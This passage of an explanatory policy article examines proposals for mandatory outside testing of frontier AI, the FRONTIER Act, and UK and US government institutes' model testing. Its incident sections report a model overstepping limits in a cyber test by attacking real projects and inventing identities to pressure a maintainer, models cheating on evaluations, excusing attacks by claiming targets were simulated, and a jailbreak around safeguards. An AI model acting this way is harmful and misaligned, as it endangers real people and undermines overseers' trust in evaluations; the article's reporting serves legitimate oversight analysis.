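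Exempting small companies from testing would leave a gap, because a small company could train a dangerous model, particularly as training becomes cheaper. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later. That could cover such a model, but it could also bring small companies back under the rules.

The framework covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could worsen any of these. It omits discrimination and election interference, which Anthropic included in its 2024 case for testing. The shorter list gives established companies fewer opportunities to add requirements that favour them.

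Each covered developer would have to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer and would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, stating any disagreements with the report and whether its redactions were appropriate. To qualify, evaluators would have to certify their independence, which might mean disclosing their funding, shareholdings and board seats.

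Anthropic also addresses "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. An agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The government or a common industry fund could pay for the work. These measures are close to the remedies that succeeded in Gujarat. But ratings and random assignment are only suggestions, so a legislature could require companies to hire an evaluator without adopting the measures that would do most to keep evaluators honest. Random assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from, and Anthropic concedes that the field is not yet mature.

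The framework lists possible powers for stopping dangerous models and possible limits on those powers. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it from releasing more models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Under one suggested limit, the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. It would need a specific violation, such as a missing report, an evaluator with a conflict of interest or too little access, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Another option would require the agency to go to court.

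These limits would make it harder for officials to punish or favour particular companies, but they would also make the evaluator much more powerful. If the developer and its evaluator both judged a model safe, an agency that disagreed could block it only by finding a problem with the evaluator, its access to the model or the paperwork. A company that captured its evaluator would therefore gain nearly as much as one that captured the regulator.

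### Regulatory markets and the FRONTIER Act

Amodei left open whether a government agency or licensed private organisations should carry out the evaluations. The private version is called a "regulatory market", in which the government sets the goal and licenses private evaluators, companies must hire one, and the evaluators compete to develop better methods. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this for AI in 2019. In 2024 Anthropic mentioned the idea in one sentence of a footnote, as something some countries might try.

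Specialised evaluators can update their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. But their customers are the companies they evaluate, so unless the government punishes leniency, an evaluator can attract customers by being lenient.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would set up such a market. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other sponsors on 23 July 2026. They drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that under the bill, an auditor certifies that a large developer follows its own safety framework, and for the very largest developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" also judges whether that framework is good enough.

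Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and the bill itself show how it differs from Anthropic's proposal:

| | Advanced AI Framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need an independent evaluator | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending | Over 10²⁶ operations, plus more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
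| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer, with random assignment as an option | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Listed violations, including a finding of significant risk | The commerce secretary's finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Fines | Rise with global revenue | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaching an emergency order |
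| State laws | Remain unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework | No new state duties on frontier transparency, auditing or incident reporting |

Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups. This is true of the rules on licensed verifiers. Annual audits would have a lower threshold of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on it. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if training became cheaper, more capable models would fall outside the rules. Fines would also take a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. A single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which is 18% of annual revenue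 for a company that earns $2 billion and less than 1% for one that earns $50 billion.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes some real protections against verifiers that favour developers. Verifiers would have to show independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. The government could order extra assessments, and Congress's auditors would report each year on how independent the verifiers were. Fees for the separate compliance audits could not depend on the result. But each developer would still choose its own verifier, with no common fund or random assignment.

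The standard is also loose, because a verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot of room for optimistic estimates of the benefits. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the prospect of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so almost all of that accountability depends on the licensing agency.

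Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft, while a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After the FRONTIER Act appeared, Germer (2026) called it a meaningful step in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, but argued that it lacked truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill's design largely supports his point about independence.

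Because the bill would limit state regulation, its eventual strength matters more. In their summary, the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic supported as the kind the bill targets. If companies managed to weaken the federal rules, states could do little to compensate. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules more than excessive ones.

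LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. In October, Democrats offered competing plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers and a Senate framework for catastrophic risks. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

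## What happened when government institutes tested models

While Congress debates whether to require outside tests, government institutes in Britain and the United States have been running voluntary ones. Typically, a developer gives an institute access to a model, the institute tests it and publishes some of its findings, and the developer or a government may then act on the results. Some of these arrangements are older than Anthropic's essay, and the essay may not have caused the later ones. They still help show how its proposal works when companies can refuse to take part.

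### Getting access

At the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. The companies he named included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But nobody published the text of an agreement, and the British press release described a shared intention to collaborate but no specific duty to hand over a model.

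In April 2024 Politico reported that Anthropic had released Claude 3 the month before without letting UK AISI test it first. Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. In its essay, published only weeks earlier, Anthropic had also called for practice runs before any compulsory tests, so Clark's remark conflicts with the essay less than it appears to.

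A reader later objected, in a comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the Politico article contained several inaccuracies and was the only source on the subject. But *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024) provides some separate evidence. It reported that UK AISI received Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release in June. This was apparently only the second model the institute had received for pre-release testing, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had supplied any. If so, the first was presumably Google's, and Politico was probably right about Claude 3.

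The American arrangement was more formal. On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with US AISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda were not binding, and NIST announced no minimum testing period and no penalty for withholding a model. Clark sounded more confident by then. He told Axios, in *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*, that the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment".

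Government institutes can download open-weight models and test them without anyone's permission. According to its blog, UK AISI tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So access is mainly a problem for the most capable models, which are closed.

### What the tests measured

The two institutes published their first joint test on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model they had tested, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and gave Anthropic their findings before the release on 22 October. They published only the American results for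 biology. In December, they published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1.

By 2026 the tests had become much more demanding. In April, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later, a newer version of the model finished in six of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

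The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions would show a gap at least that large by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because it had not been achieved before.

UK AISI could not determine from the April test whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn noted in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*. The institute has also found that an agent's measured ability changes with the amount of computation it is allowed, and that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score of three in ten therefore depends on how much computation the testers allow and how carefully they check the transcripts for cheating.

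The trend across models is probably more informative than any single score. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that frontier models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A developer mostly sees its own models before release, while a government institute can test several companies' models on the same tasks. This supports Anthropic's 2024 claim that testing would build governments' own expertise.

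### When a test reaches real people

In a July 2026 test, UK AISI asked AI agents to break into a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI wrote in its *Incident Report* that it had found no resulting real-world harm, but that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

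UK AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It has since tightened its network controls and begun introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Testers often have to switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, so a law that required more testing would give more organisations access to more unguarded models. The comparison with cars and medicines doesn't bring out this risk, which applies to private testers as well as governments. IT Pro, which also covered the dispute in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, has traced misconfigurations behind incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic models to Irregular, a private testing firm.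 Any scheme for licensing evaluators should therefore check how well they contain models, as well as how independent they are.

Some later models seemed to behave better. In simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Better training may explain the drop, or the newer models may recognise tests more often, a point on which Anthropic and UK AISI disagree. But in September, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

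A model's belief that it is being tested can also be used to excuse its bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the original test for UK AISI and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommended that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because developers could otherwise explain away almost any bad result.

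### What the public gets to see

UK AISI has published a fair amount. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, covered two years of testing, and the institute has named the models in several of its cyber tests. It disclosed the July incident a week after discovering it, even though this was embarrassing.

In early June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release. He divided responsibility for testing among several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), instead of giving CAISI the central role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

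If officials did give that instruction, it was not absolute. In July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models, a result favorable to American developers.

Secrecy is partly justified, because a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. But an institute can publish the result without the method, much as UK AISI did when it reported how often Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack. If an institute doesn't publish even the result, outsiders cannot tell whether the government tested a model well or whether the developer fixed anything.

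### What governments did with the findings

In 2024 the institutes could advise companies but could not stop a release. The first time the US government ordered a company to restrict a model, it used export controls.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model without the strict biology and cyber safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The reported trigger was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. The outside researchers who found it worked for Amazon, not a government institute.

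Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave no more help with malicious activities than other public models. The Center for AI Safety replied that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for public release, so if users could easily get around Fable's safeguards, Fable might be dangerous too. Who was right depends on how severe the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed scale for measuring severity. Anthropic called for one when the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June.

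By then, Anthropic had worked with the government on a system to detect and block such jailbreaks. The episode partly resembled the process in the 2024 essay, in that someone found a danger, the company changed the model's safeguards, and the model went back on sale. This took less than three weeks. But Anthropic had no published test to pass and no way of knowing beforehand what would satisfy the government. A ban based on nationality was also a poor fit for the problem, since an American could have used the same jailbreak.

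In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". According to a Financial Times report cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic approach, with CAISI and the NSA helping to set the standards.

It remained unclear how voluntary all this was. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) recounts that in July CNBC's sources described the administration as deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, but weeks earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A company that had just watched a competitor lose its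 newest model for 19 days would probably treat a request almost as an order. Some formal duties may follow, since Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

### Britain loses its place in the queue

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first letting UK AISI test it, the Financial Times reported, although comparable American organisations had access. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That is true only if Claude 3 doesn't count, perhaps because testing was not yet routine in early 2024.

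British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". He argued that the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the decision set a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

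The British government was more relaxed in public, pointing out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week. Anthropic gave no explanation, but a likely reason emerged later in the month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) described a White House request that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a US official told it that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

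The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Giving defenders a short head start is reasonable when a model can find unfixed vulnerabilities. But the need for a head start is a weaker reason to keep the model from an allied government's testers, who might find a problem the Americans missed.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the policy, as The Straits Times recounted in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, has a section on testing by UK AISI, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). So the institute had probably regained early access to Anthropic's most capable models within about two months.

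### Trust, standards and mutual recognition

Anthropic hoped in 2024 that a testing regime would give people more confidence in AI systems, and that countries would develop shared standards and try out mutual recognition agreements. Under such an agreement, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests.

Shared standards have made the most progress. UK AISI publicly released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024. A year later, an international group of institutes jointly tested how AI agents handle fraud, cybersecurity threats and sensitive information. Their network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice. The institutes now share tools and methods, but they have not agreed on the level of danger at which a model fails, which was the issue in the dispute over Fable 5.

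It is hard to say whether the tests have made people trust AI more. In a 2026 Pew Research Center study, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, which doesn't suggest that testing has reassured them. The institutes themselves may still have earned some trust. UK AISI's account of its own failure in July is a better reason to believe its other findings than a run of favourable results would be.

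Mutual recognition of test results has barely begun. The need for it was clear by 2024, when Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. Governments came closest that year, when UK AISI shared its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart and the two institutes then divided the work of testing the upgraded model. Even then, neither government agreed to accept the other's result in place of its own. There was also little to recognise, because neither country required a model to pass a test before release. By September 2026 the two governments could not rely on both being able to test the same model before its release.
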